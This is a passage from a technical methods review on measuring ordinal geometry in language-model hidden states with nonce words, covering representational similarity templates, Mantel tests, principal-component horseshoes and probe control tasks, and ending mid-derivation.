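Carrier sentences help even more. Park and colleagues measured words inside the random walk, where each word follows one of its neighbours. In the carrier sentence "The [word] is a quantity", every nonce word follows "The", so if the order still appears, the model must have carried it over from the preamble. The order can't come from blending with the adjacent word in the test sentence, though blending in the preamble could still have created it.

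### Adjacent comparisons in a prompt

Comparisons such as "sarnu is smaller than pelkod" avoid numerals, and shuffling them removes the link between a word's rank and its position in the list. Unlike bare pairs, they give the direction of the order. But the model has to combine several comparisons to order all the words, and it may not do so.

In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this using models' answers. Words far apart in the order should be the easiest to compare if a model reads ranks from a line, but the hardest if it works through the comparisons one by one, because distant pairs require more steps. They gave language models people's names and described an arbitrary height order by comparing adjacent people. They also asked about familiar orders, such as countries by population, without giving any comparisons.

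For 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar orders and fell with distance for the new ones. When the models could reason in writing before answering, 18 of 19 needed more reasoning for distant pairs in the new orders. This is good evidence that most of the models did not answer by reading a newly formed line, though their hidden states could still have contained one that they didn't use. Russin and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found better performance on distant pairs even when the prompt supplied the order.

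Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers on an ordered set of seven images of handwritten characters, using only adjacent pairs. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the network inferred the order of distant pairs, and its internal representations of pairs were arranged by their distance in rank. When every prompt gave a new order, the network learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. It could judge distant pairs only if they included an item from one end of the order, and its representations were not arranged by distance.

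Such networks could learn to infer distant pairs from a prompt when training included distant pairs, or when the researchers first trained them to fit straight-line relationships. Geerts and colleagues also found that, for six of the seven language models tested, telling the model to imagine the items on a number line helped more than telling it to imagine a circle. A nonce-word experiment should avoid the number-line instruction because it could introduce the geometry of numbers.

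If nonce words show no line after adjacent comparisons, the preamble may have been too difficult. If they do, list position and numerals are not the cause, but blending could be, because each word shares sentences with its neighbours in rank. The researcher can test for blending by putting the same pairs in neutral statements, such as "sarnu was next to pelkod in a drawer". If the line is equally strong with these statements, it comes from the pairing rather than from "smaller than".

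In a set of adjacent comparisons, the end words "glorp" and "dufra" each appear once, and every other word appears twice. The researcher can repeat the analysis without the end words to check whether they create most of the pattern.

### Adjacent comparisons in training

In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) put the order into a model's weights instead of its prompt. The models were one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters, trained on adjacent comparisons between 10, 15 or 20 meaningless tokens. They learned to compare distant tokens correctly, though the training data included no such comparisons. The token embeddings formed a line, and with 15 tokens, position along the line correlated with rank at 0.96.

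The tokens had no spelling and no learned associations, so this is strong evidence that local comparisons can create a global order. It supports an explanation of how pretraining might order real words, but doesn't show that a prompt would order nonce words. The line was also temporary. It weakened with further training, and Singh reports results from when accuracy on distant pairs was highest.

Singh explains the line with a minimum-norm argument. Suppose the network compares items using a score $s_i = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i$, where **w** has length 1, and training requires each item to score at least γ more than the one below it. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favours the shortest vectors that meet this requirement:

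$$\min \sum_i \lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}-s_i \ge \gamma$$

Any part of a vector at right angles to **w** adds length without changing the score, so the best solution has none. All the items therefore lie on a single line, and the problem reduces to choosing scores with the smallest sum of squares. For N items,

$$\sum_i s_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}(s_j-s_i)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma^2}{N}\sum_{i<j}(j-i)^2$$

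The first two expressions are equal only when the scores average zero, and the last two only when every gap is exactly γ. The solution is therefore unique and equally spaced. For five items and γ = 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 10.

In the experiments, the gaps were wider at the ends. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour, which would let them drift outward with a smaller penalty. But the minimisation already includes this difference, and its solution is still equally spaced. Moving the end items out to −3 and 3 doubles the sum of squares to 20.

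The loss function offers a better explanation. The argument assumes a fixed margin, γ, beyond which a wider gap brings no benefit. Singh trained the networks with cross-entropy, which continues to reward wider gaps, though by less and less. If λ is the strength of the weight decay and $g_k$ is the gap above item k, the best solution on a line satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g_k}} = 2\lambda\,\lvert s_1 + \dots + s_k\rvert$$

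The right side is largest in the middle of the order, where the sum includes all the negative scores. The left side falls as the gap grows, so the middle gaps must be the smallest. Widening an end gap moves one item outward, while widening a middle gap moves half the items. This is close to Singh's intuition but depends on a different objective from the one in the proof.

A learned order of this kind could therefore produce wide gaps at the ends of a nonce-word line, but so could list position, which models track most precisely at the ends of a list.

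## Measuring the geometry and comparing conditions

A wide gap near one end of a line can look like a boundary between two groups. The analysis therefore has to keep two claims apart: that the words are in order, and that the order has an extra jump at a particular point. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the layers and the token that represents each word, then record the hidden state of every word in every carrier sentence.
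2. Average each word's hidden states over the carrier sentences to get its centroid.
3. Compute the distances between all pairs of centroids.
4. Correlate these distances with the smooth template to measure order, and separately estimate any extra distance at the boundary.
5. Shuffle the ranks to check whether the match with the smooth template could be due to chance.
6. Repeat all of this with new assignments, and compare conditions within each assignment.

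The second and third steps add some error of their own. A word's hidden state varies from one carrier sentence to another, and averaging over m sentences only reduces this variation. If σ² is the variance that remains after removing what each sentence does to all words alike, the expected squared distance between two centroids is

$$\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}{m}$$

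A word with unstable hidden states therefore looks further from every other word than it is. Cacioli's digit-boundary study used only four sentences for the centroids, so this term could matter there. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a remedy from brain imaging. The researcher splits the data in two, computes the difference between two items in each half, and multiplies the two differences. Independent noise in the two halves then averages out.

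Cosine distance also depends on any component that all the words share, so subtracting the average centroid before measuring will change cosine distances but not Euclidean distances.

### Order without a jump, and a jump without order

A high correlation with the smooth rank template is weak evidence of a full ordering. If a model sorts 17 words into a group of six and a group of eleven, with no order inside either group, the distance is 0 within a group and 1 between groups. These distances still have a correlation of 0.63 with the template, because words in different groups tend to be further apart in rank than words in the same group.

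Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, warn against the "single-model-significance fallacy", treating one template's significant correlation as support for that template in particular. For ordinal structure, the simplest safeguard is to repeat the correlation within each group. A group of six words has 15 pairs and a group of eleven has 55, enough to see whether the order continues within the groups.

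The opposite mistake is to take an order for a category. Cacioli reports that the main axis of variation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average correlation of 0.83 with whether a number had one digit or two. But 17 evenly spaced items on a line, with no jump at all, would give the same figure:

$$\frac{8.5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{6}{17}\times\tfrac{11}{17}}}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.83$$

Here 8.5 is the difference between the two groups' average ranks, and √24 is the standard deviation of the ranks 1 to 17. The result is the highest possible Spearman correlation for a 6–11 split, so the axis separates the two groups perfectly, which is true of any axis that follows the order.

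### A jump of 1.0 on two different scales

The boundary template in the digit-boundary study adds a jump of λ = 1.0 to both the log distances for numerals and the rank distances for nonce words. This jump is large on the log scale but small on the rank scale.

How much this matters depends on how similar the smooth and boundary templates are. Let V be the variance of the smooth distances, C their covariance with crossing the boundary, and p the share of pairs that cross it. The Pearson correlation between the templates, which uses the distances themselves instead of their ranks, is then

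$$r = \frac{V + \lambda C}{\sqrt{V\,\bigl(V + 2\lambda C + \lambda^2 p(1-p)\bigr)}}$$

In both conditions, 66 of the 136 pairs cross, so p is 0.485. For ranks, the average distance is 6 over all pairs and 8.5 over crossing pairs, so C is 0.485 × (8.5 − 6), or 1.21.

| | Nonce words (ranks) | Numerals 4 to 20 (logs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average smooth distance | 6 | 0.565 |
| Average for crossing pairs | 8.5 | 0.850 |
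| Variance, V | 15 | 0.154 |
| Covariance with crossing, C | 1.21 | 0.138 |
| Correlation between the templates, r | 0.996 | 0.903 |
| Advantage if the data match the boundary template exactly | 0.004 | 0.097 |
| The same advantage with Spearman correlations | 0.006 | 0.039 |

If each set of words had exactly its predicted jump, nonce words would gain only 0.004 and numerals would gain 0.097. The study used Spearman correlations, which narrow the difference to about sevenfold. On the log scale, a jump of 1.0 already puts all 66 crossing pairs above all the others, so a larger jump would not change the ranks.

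The difference between two templates' Pearson correlations can exceed these values. Its maximum over all possible data is √(2(1 − r)), which is about 0.09 for the nonce words and 0.44 for the numerals. The published values for ordered nonce words, +0.004 to +0.017, are therefore possible, but they are on a much more compressed scale than the values for numerals.

The template would have to add about 10 ranks to give the nonce words a jump of the same relative size, because one log unit is 2.5 standard deviations of the log distances, and 2.5 standard deviations of the rank distances is 9.9 ranks. The next table uses this conversion to show the advantage that noise-free data would give when the true jump is equally large in both conditions.

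| True jump in the data | Advantage, nonce words | Advantage, numerals |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.004 | −0.097 |
| 2 ranks, or 0.2 log units | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| 4 ranks, or 0.4 log units | +0.023 | +0.017 |
| 10 ranks, or 1 log unit | +0.041 | +0.097 |

A small jump counts in favour of the boundary template with nonce words but against it with numerals, and only large jumps score higher with numerals than with nonce words, so the mismatch doesn't simply shrink the result for nonce words. The table can't convert the published values into jumps because real data are noisy, but it shows that the ratio of two advantages isn't the ratio of two jumps. Cacioli treats the two ratios as the same in claiming that the effect is "3–10×" smaller.

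The same problem weakens the control at 15. The smooth distances among the numbers 11 to 19 reach only 0.55, so a jump of 1.0 is nearly twice the range. In otherwise smooth data, the boundary template would fit better only if the true jump exceeded about 0.18 log units, nearly three times the average step. The comparison of neighbouring numbers is better evidence here, and it shows nothing unusual at 15.

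All of this assumes that the study's code followed the published formulas literally. If the code divided the smooth distances by their standard deviation before adding 1.0, perfectly matching data would gain 0.041 with nonce words and 0.033 with numerals, so the two conditions would be roughly comparable. The paper doesn't state whether the code did this. In the Weber's law study, Cacioli standardised the templates before correlating them, but standardising a finished template, with the 1.0 already added, doesn't change any correlation.

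A regression avoids the question altogether:

$$\text{distance}_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\, d_{ij} + \gamma\, b_{ij}$$

Here d is the smooth distance, b marks the crossing pairs, and γ is the extra distance across the boundary, estimated from the data instead of fixed in advance. Dividing γ by the average measured distance gives a jump size comparable across conditions. Cacioli ran this kind of regression on the numerals but reported only the template comparison for the nonce words.

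### A false boundary from uneven spacing

The regression still assumes that the words are evenly spaced except at the jump. The nonce words could instead have no jump and be spaced like the logarithms of 4 to 20, with steps that get narrower toward the high end. This could happen if the preamble paired the words with numerals, or if the model's code for list position is more compressed for later items, as Zhou found.

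The rank-based boundary template then has a Spearman correlation 0.012 higher than the smooth one, even though there is no boundary. Five of the six ordered values in the digit-boundary study are 0.012 or smaller. Compressed spacing could therefore explain most of the "trace" of a boundary that Cacioli attributes to order.

A boundary sweep can distinguish a compressed line from an evenly spaced line with a true jump. The researcher computes the advantage for a break after each word, not only the sixth. The table uses Pearson correlations to compare the two lines, where the true jump is two ranks and comes after the sixth word.

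| Break after word | Compressed line, no jump | Even line, jump after word 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.017 | −0.003 |
| 3 | +0.026 | −0.002 |
| 5 | +0.018 | +0.006 |
| 6 | +0.011 | +0.012 |
| 7 | +0.003 | +0.005 |
| 9 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 12 | −0.028 | −0.013 |

The two lines are almost indistinguishable at the sixth word. Over the whole sweep, the true jump gives a narrow peak in the right place, while the compressed line gives a broad hump centred on the third word. Wide gaps at both ends, like those in Singh's trained networks, would raise the values near those ends.

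Cacioli's controls at 15 and 150 are two points from such a sweep, but each uses different numbers. A full sweep on one set of items is more informative because only the position of the break changes.

The researcher has to name the expected position before running the sweep, because one of the 16 possible breaks between 17 words will always score highest. If all positions were equally likely to score highest, the predicted one would do so by chance 1 time in 16, so one sweep can't establish a boundary by itself. The same peak in sweeps over many assignments would be much stronger evidence.

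### What a Mantel test shuffles

The Mantel test checks for order by shuffling the ranks while the measured distances stay fixed. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that match at least as well}}{10{,}001}$$

Cacioli ran this many shuffles at every layer, and p was below 0.001 at all the primary layers for the numbers 4 to 20. Those seventeen items are enough for shuffling to work, although Nili and colleagues set their toolbox to require at least 20 because they had not validated the test for small sets.

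In the no-order condition, shuffling the ranks is equivalent to drawing a new assignment, because the model never receives the ranks and its hidden states would be identical under any assignment. The 10,000 shuffles therefore show how much the correlation varies across assignments, with no need to run the model again.

This equivalence fails in the ordered condition. The Mantel test compares **H**(π), the hidden states when the preamble states the assignment π, with shuffled ranks σ. Testing a new assignment would mean comparing **H**(σ) with σ, which requires running the model with a preamble that states σ. Shuffling can show that the hidden states match the stated order better than chance, but not whether they would match another stated order as well. The matched list has the same limitation when its words stay in one sequence, because the hidden states may depend on that sequence.

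A Mantel test also can't establish the jump. As Nili and colleagues explain, shuffling labels simulates data that are unrelated to both templates. Establishing the jump requires testing whether one template fits better than the other when both are related to the data. In the digit-boundary study, the significant Mantel tests support the order of the numbers but don't give a p-value for the boundary advantage.

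The partial Mantel test looks more suitable because it measures the association with one matrix while controlling for another. Population geneticists use it for similar questions. *Glacial History and Landscape Features Shape the Hierarchical Population Genetic Structure* tests whether caribou herds on opposite sides of a landscape feature differ genetically more than the distance between them would predict. Its matrix codes pairs of herds as 0 if they are on the same side and 1 if they are on opposite sides, which corresponds to the boundary term.

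However, *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) reports simulations in which both the simple and the partial test missed their intended false-positive rate when the data were autocorrelated, meaning that nearby items had similar values. It attributes the problem to the shuffling. Ordered words are autocorrelated by definition, and shuffling them destroys the smooth order along with any boundary, so the shuffled data don't resemble an ordered line without a jump.

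Cacioli used an ordinary F-test for the regression on numerals. This test treats the 136 distances as independent, though they come from only 17 items, so its p-values are probably too small. *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity*, a 2024 paper on telling species apart, instead uses a jackknife, which leaves out one individual at a time and recomputes the result.

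The method in *Approaches to biological species delimitation* is also useful in practice for nonce words, because if the jump disappears when one word is left out, that word created it.

### Agreement across layers

The boundary template won at all 17 of Mistral's primary layers, but these are not 17 independent confirmations. Each layer only adds to the hidden state it receives, so a gap that forms at one layer is still there at the next unless something removes it. Cacioli likewise describes the boundary features as accumulating from layer to layer. The layers also share the same words, sentences and ranks, so a chance quirk in any of these will affect every layer.

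Cacioli's Weber's law study has a similar count, with logarithmic spacing found in all 96 combinations of model, type of quantity and layer. These combinations came from two models and three types of quantity, so there were at most six separate results, each measured at 16 layers.

Correcting for multiple tests, as Cacioli did, limits false positives from searching many layers, but it doesn't make the layers independent evidence. A better approach is to choose a set of layers in advance and average over them, so that each assignment contributes one number per model.

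The profile across layers is still useful as a description. Cacioli suggests that the embedding layer, which converts tokens to vectors, already separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, but the boundary advantage was absent at the early layers. The template's oversized jump might hide a small early gap, or the separation might form later than Cacioli proposes. Estimating γ by regression at each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

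### Intervals over assignments and evidence for a null

The assignment is a better unit of replication. Each assignment gives a difference between the ordered and matched lists, and the spread of these differences gives an interval around their average.

A claim that an effect is absent should also rest on an interval. A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. An equivalence test checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin the researcher chose beforehand. In its usual form, the effect counts as negligible if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

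Suppose a researcher considers a jump of less than one rank too small to matter. The estimated jump averages 0.3 ranks across the assignments, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Assignments | 90% interval for the jump, in ranks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.46 to 1.06 | Undecided |
| 20 | −0.01 to 0.61 | Smaller than the margin |

With five assignments, the jump isn't significantly different from zero, but the data can't exclude a jump of a full rank. Twenty assignments are enough to exclude it. The digit-boundary study describes a single mapping of nonce words to ranks, so it gives no interval for the jump across assignments. Its "clean null" in the condition without an order is a set of small values with no margin to compare them with.

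An equivalence test on the average correlation would be pointless in the no-order condition, because that average is exactly zero over all assignments. The test is useful for the difference between the ordered and matched lists, and for the size of a jump.

Intervals over assignments of the same 17 words support conclusions only about those words. The experiment needs several word sets to generalise to others. Schütt and colleagues address a similar problem in neuroscience, where results should hold for new people and new stimuli. They use a bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement to estimate how much a result would vary. When the same item is drawn twice, they leave out the distance between the two copies.

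Resampling people and stimuli together in the obvious way counts the measurement noise three times, which makes the intervals too wide. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining it with the two separate bootstraps:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\,(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

A nonce-word experiment could treat models as the participants and words as the stimuli. Six models, two of them closely related, would be a small sample for this.

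### Horseshoes in principal components

Researchers often plot the first two principal components before running any of these tests. An ordered set of items frequently forms an arch or horseshoe in this plot, which can look like a ring or like a set with a special middle group.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain why. They studied items evenly spaced on a line whose measured dissimilarity levels off with distance:

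$$P_{ij} = 1 - e^{-|i-j|/n}$$

Distances between nearby items are accurate, but distances between far-apart items are too small. With x as an item's position from 0 to 1, the two strongest patterns of variation are approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)). The first separates the two ends, and the second separates the middle from both ends. Plotting one against the other produces a horseshoe, even though the items differ in only one respect.

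The blending model for neighbouring words has this property in an extreme form, since its distances stop growing after three steps. Karkada and colleagues derive a similar series of alternating sines and cosines for open-ended sequences such as years. An arch in a plot of nonce words is therefore expected from order alone, without a second property such as typicality or extremeness.

The plot can also put the end items in the wrong place. The first pattern peaks at x ≈ 0.93 and then falls, so the last item has a lower value than some of those before it. A researcher who reads ranks from the first component alone could conclude that the model misorders the highest-ranked words, even though the distance matrix would show them in the right order.

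An arch of this kind doesn't affect the Spearman correlation as long as distance depends only on the difference in rank and always increases with it, because the pairs stay in the same order however much the longer distances shrink. Pearson correlations and the regression do change, so it is worth checking whether a jump remains after replacing the distances with their ranks.

A strong boundary can produce two separate arches. Diaconis and colleagues found two such arches, or horseshoes, in the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives, one for each party. The first component separated the parties, and the next two arranged the members within them. The first component's eigenvalue, a measure of the pattern's strength, was 0.132, compared with 0.008 and 0.006 for the others. For nonce words, two separate arches would be much better evidence of a boundary than a single arch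 with a slightly wider gap.

An apparent second dimension can be a harmonic of the first and hide a real one. *Manifold learning* (2023) gives the example of a long, thin strip, which an eigenvector method can plot as a curve because the second component repeats the long direction instead of showing the width. In the same way, a long ordered list could push differences in spelling out of the first two components, so a plot without those differences wouldn't rule out an effect of spelling.

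Cacioli also reports that the main local direction of the number line at 10 was 82 to 90 degrees from its direction at other positions. But unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, and a curved line changes direction everywhere. The angle would support a boundary at 10 only if the same calculation gave clearly smaller angles between pairs of ordinary positions.

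### Different matrices, same information

Two conditions can also carry the same information but have different distance matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, using four artificial neurons that respond to positions on a ring. Each neuron responds to half the ring, and their preferred positions are a quarter-turn apart.

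Rotating all four preferences by an angle φ doesn't change what the neurons encode, since an adjusted linear readout can still recover every position perfectly. But the similarity between two stimuli a quarter-turn apart is sin φ cos φ, which rises from 0 to ½ as φ goes from 0 to 45 degrees. In an RSA comparison, the original and rotated versions would therefore look like different representations.

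The result depends on the ring's symmetry, so it applies more directly to weekdays than to a list from smallest to largest, which has two distinct ends. More generally, a lower correlation with a template doesn't mean the model has less information about the order. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from small networks trained to output two features of unequal difficulty. The similarity between networks didn't reliably reflect which features they shared, because some features took up more of the representation than others. Likewise, a stated order might occupy such a small part of a nonce word's hidden state that spelling dominates the distances, and still be fully available to later layers.

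## Checking that the probe did not supply the order

A probe can detect an order that RSA misses, but one with enough adjustable weights can also learn whatever ranks the researcher gives it.

Even with nonce words, a probe can supply the order itself. Suppose a researcher assigns ranks to 17 nonce words, doesn't show the ranks to the model, and trains a probe to predict them from the hidden states. The probe may fit the ranks perfectly, which makes it look as if the model had ordered the words. To catch this error, the researcher has to keep the same hidden states and retrain the probe on different labels.

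Changing only the labels isn't enough either, because random labels can't reveal whether a probe relied on wording. They break the link between label and wording along with every other link. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a probe distinguished two groups of tasks with 99.75% accuracy but scored 48.75%, about chance, when trained on random labels. But the groups also differed in wording, and a classifier using only weighted word counts did well too. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore pairs shuffled labels with a classifier trained on short character sequences from the text. Tests of ordinal structure can control for wording by using nonce words with varied assignments, and can check whether the probe supplied the order by changing the labels.

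### A random label for every word

The standard label control comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task has four steps:

1. Give each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, keeping the tags about as common as they are in real text.
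2. Relabel the whole corpus, so that every occurrence of a word has its random tag regardless of context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

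| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on the real tags (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

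### The dispute over selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore rewards probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. Instead of using a control task, they proposed measuring how much more the hidden state reveals about the label than the word alone does.

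Their proposal is especially useful for ranks. Write T for the rank, H for the hidden state and W for the word, and let I be mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The gain is

$$G = I(T;H) - I(T;W)$$

Under a single assignment, the word determines the rank. If the hidden state identifies the word, both terms equal log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, and the gain is zero even if the model represents the order perfectly. If each word has every rank equally often over many assignments, the word carries no information about the rank, so anything a probe recovers about rank must come from the context. A probing study of stated order therefore needs more than one assignment.

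Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that their measure leaves out how easily a probe can extract the information. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure this. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this with more and more data. With K possible labels and block boundaries t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length in bits is

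$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\bigl(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{hidden states}\bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs few examples compresses the later labels well, so the code is short.

In ELMo's embedding layer, a large probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so selectivity, the difference between the two, was −2.6 points. This layer has no context, so a probe can't tell the noun "love" from the verb, but it can memorise one random tag per word. Description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

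Specifying a single order of 17 words takes only log₂(17!), or about 48 bits, so description length would be uninformative for one nonce-word assignment. It could be useful with hundreds of assignments.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, argued that success on a control task can depend on the model as well as the probe. They compared the language model GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights. With random weights, accuracy on random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe. If only the probe were responsible, the score should be about the same for any hidden states, so the trained model evidently makes words easier to identify.

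A control score has to come from the same model, layer and type of word as the result it accompanies. For example, nonce words may be harder to identify than numerals because they take several tokens. A probe would then memorise random labels for them less well, so its selectivity could be higher for nonce words even if they were no better ordered.

### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Hewitt and Liang's method, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) applied the original version to part-of-speech tags in six languages, and selectivity was positive at every layer for every language except Igbo. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used selectivity to track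 12 properties during the training of two models. For numerical properties, it subtracted R² values (the share of variance that the probe explains) instead of accuracies, which is the natural version for ranks.

The control can still change a conclusion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could recover an object's colour from six models. The right colour was among a probe's top ten guesses at least 82% of the time, but the control probes did as well or better. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could succeed just by learning which answers were possible.

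Some studies assign the random labels to positions instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gave the same random label to all hidden states at the same point in a chain of reasoning, since a probe might succeed by detecting how far the reasoning had progressed. A nonce-word experiment could do the same for each position in the preamble's list.

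Other studies shuffle the labels separately for every example. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task fell to 33.2% after such a shuffle, which is chance. This is a weaker test because the shuffled labels contain no pattern to carry over to new examples, so even a probe that memorises every word would score at chance. The shuffle can reveal faults such as test data leaking into training, but it can't reveal whether a probe relies on word identity.

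### Seventeen words in 4,096 dimensions

Part-of-speech probes learn from hundreds of thousands of words, whereas an ordinal experiment may have 17 or 26 items. A linear probe for 17 centroids in a 4,096-dimensional model has to satisfy

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b = r_i \qquad (i = 1,\dots,17)$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of word i. There are 17 equations and 4,097 unknowns. They have an exact solution for any ranks at all, unless some centroid is an exact combination of the others with weights that sum to 1. The probe can therefore fit all 17! (about 356 trillion) orders perfectly. Treating each of eight carrier sentences as a separate example raises the number of equations only to 136.

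The same arithmetic explains the perfect fit (an R² of 1.0) in Cacioli's study of Weber's law, so the fit could not show which layer represented magnitude best. The direction the probe found also isn't unique, because 26 equations leave 4,071 degrees of freedom. In the digit-boundary study, Cacioli trained a similar probe on 17 centroids to separate one-digit from two-digit numbers, but such a probe could separate any other two groups of those numbers just as well.

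Selectivity computed on the training data doesn't help. The probe fits both the real ranks and the shuffled ranks with an R² of 1.0, so selectivity is zero even when the words form a perfect line.

Larger datasets can have the same problem. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained probes to read several ordered properties from three models, using 4,000 hidden states for training and 1,000 for testing. One property was bracket depth, the number of brackets open at a given point, from 0 to 10. The depth probes reached at least 99% accuracy in training but only 53 to 57% in testing. Bassi and Tomar think this probably happened because depth was closely tied to particular bracket characters, so the probes learned shortcuts that failed on new examples.

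This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the probe could reach the same training accuracy even if it were wrong. Gemma 2 2B, one of the three models, has 2,304 dimensions. For points in general position, a linear boundary can almost always fit an arbitrary two-way labelling when the number of points is less than about twice the number of dimensions, and 4,000 points is below that limit. The test accuracy is well above the 9% expected from guessing among 11 depths, but a classifier given only the bracket character would be a fairer baseline.

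The geometric evidence has a similar weakness. One direction accounted for more than 90% of the variation among the average hidden states for each depth, and Bassi and Tomar interpret this as a one-dimensional curve. But in the layer of Gemma 2 2B that they plot, depth 0 stands apart and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. A direction that separates "no open brackets" from "some" could account for most of the variation without putting the depths in order.

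At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, their probe for the size of numbers had an R² of 0.99 in training and −2.92 in testing. Its squared error in testing was therefore almost four times that of always predicting the average.

### Shuffled ranks and held-out words

A rank probe needs test data that it can't have memorised. Putting the same words in new carrier sentences isn't enough, because the probe may have memorised a rank for each word. If a probe trained on shuffled ranks predicts them in new sentences as well as it predicts the real ranks, it is recognising words.

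Holding out whole words is a stricter test. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* when they probed for how many times a letter occurs in a word. No word appeared in both the training and test data, so they considered a control task unnecessary.

With only 17 words, the usual method is to leave out one word at a time and predict its rank from the other 16. The result for words with no order is not zero, however. If all the words are equally far apart, a linear probe with the smallest possible weights predicts the average of the remaining ranks. When the missing rank is r, that average is

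$$\frac{153-r}{16}$$

which falls as r rises. The predicted and actual ranks therefore have a correlation of exactly −1, and R² is 1 − (17/16)², or −0.13. The researcher should repeat the whole procedure with shuffled ranks and compare the real score with those results instead of with zero.

Held-out words don't rule out an effect of spelling. In the earlier example with three "-nol" words at ranks 1 to 3 and three "-dap" words at ranks 4 to 6, a probe could place an unseen "-nol" word near the bottom by its ending alone. Changing the assignment would expose this:

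| What the probe reads | New carrier sentences | Held-out words | New assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised rank for each word | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Spelling that happens to follow the ranks | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Position in a list given in rank order | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The stated rank | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

None of the three tests separates stated rank from list position, so the preamble still has to present the ranks in shuffled order.

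### Training on one assignment and testing on another

In a cross-assignment test, the researcher trains the probe on hidden states from prompts that state one order, then tests it on prompts that give the same words a different order. A probe that relies on word identity will keep predicting the ranks from the training order.

Suppose five nonce words have identity vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the model adds a signal for the stated rank along one further direction, **u**:

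$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{e}_{\text{word}} + a\,(\text{rank} - 3)\,\mathbf{u}$$

The strength of the rank signal is a. The researcher trains a linear probe on assignment A, choosing the smallest weights that fit it exactly. For a word with rank $r_A$ in A and $r_B$ in a new assignment, B, the probe predicts

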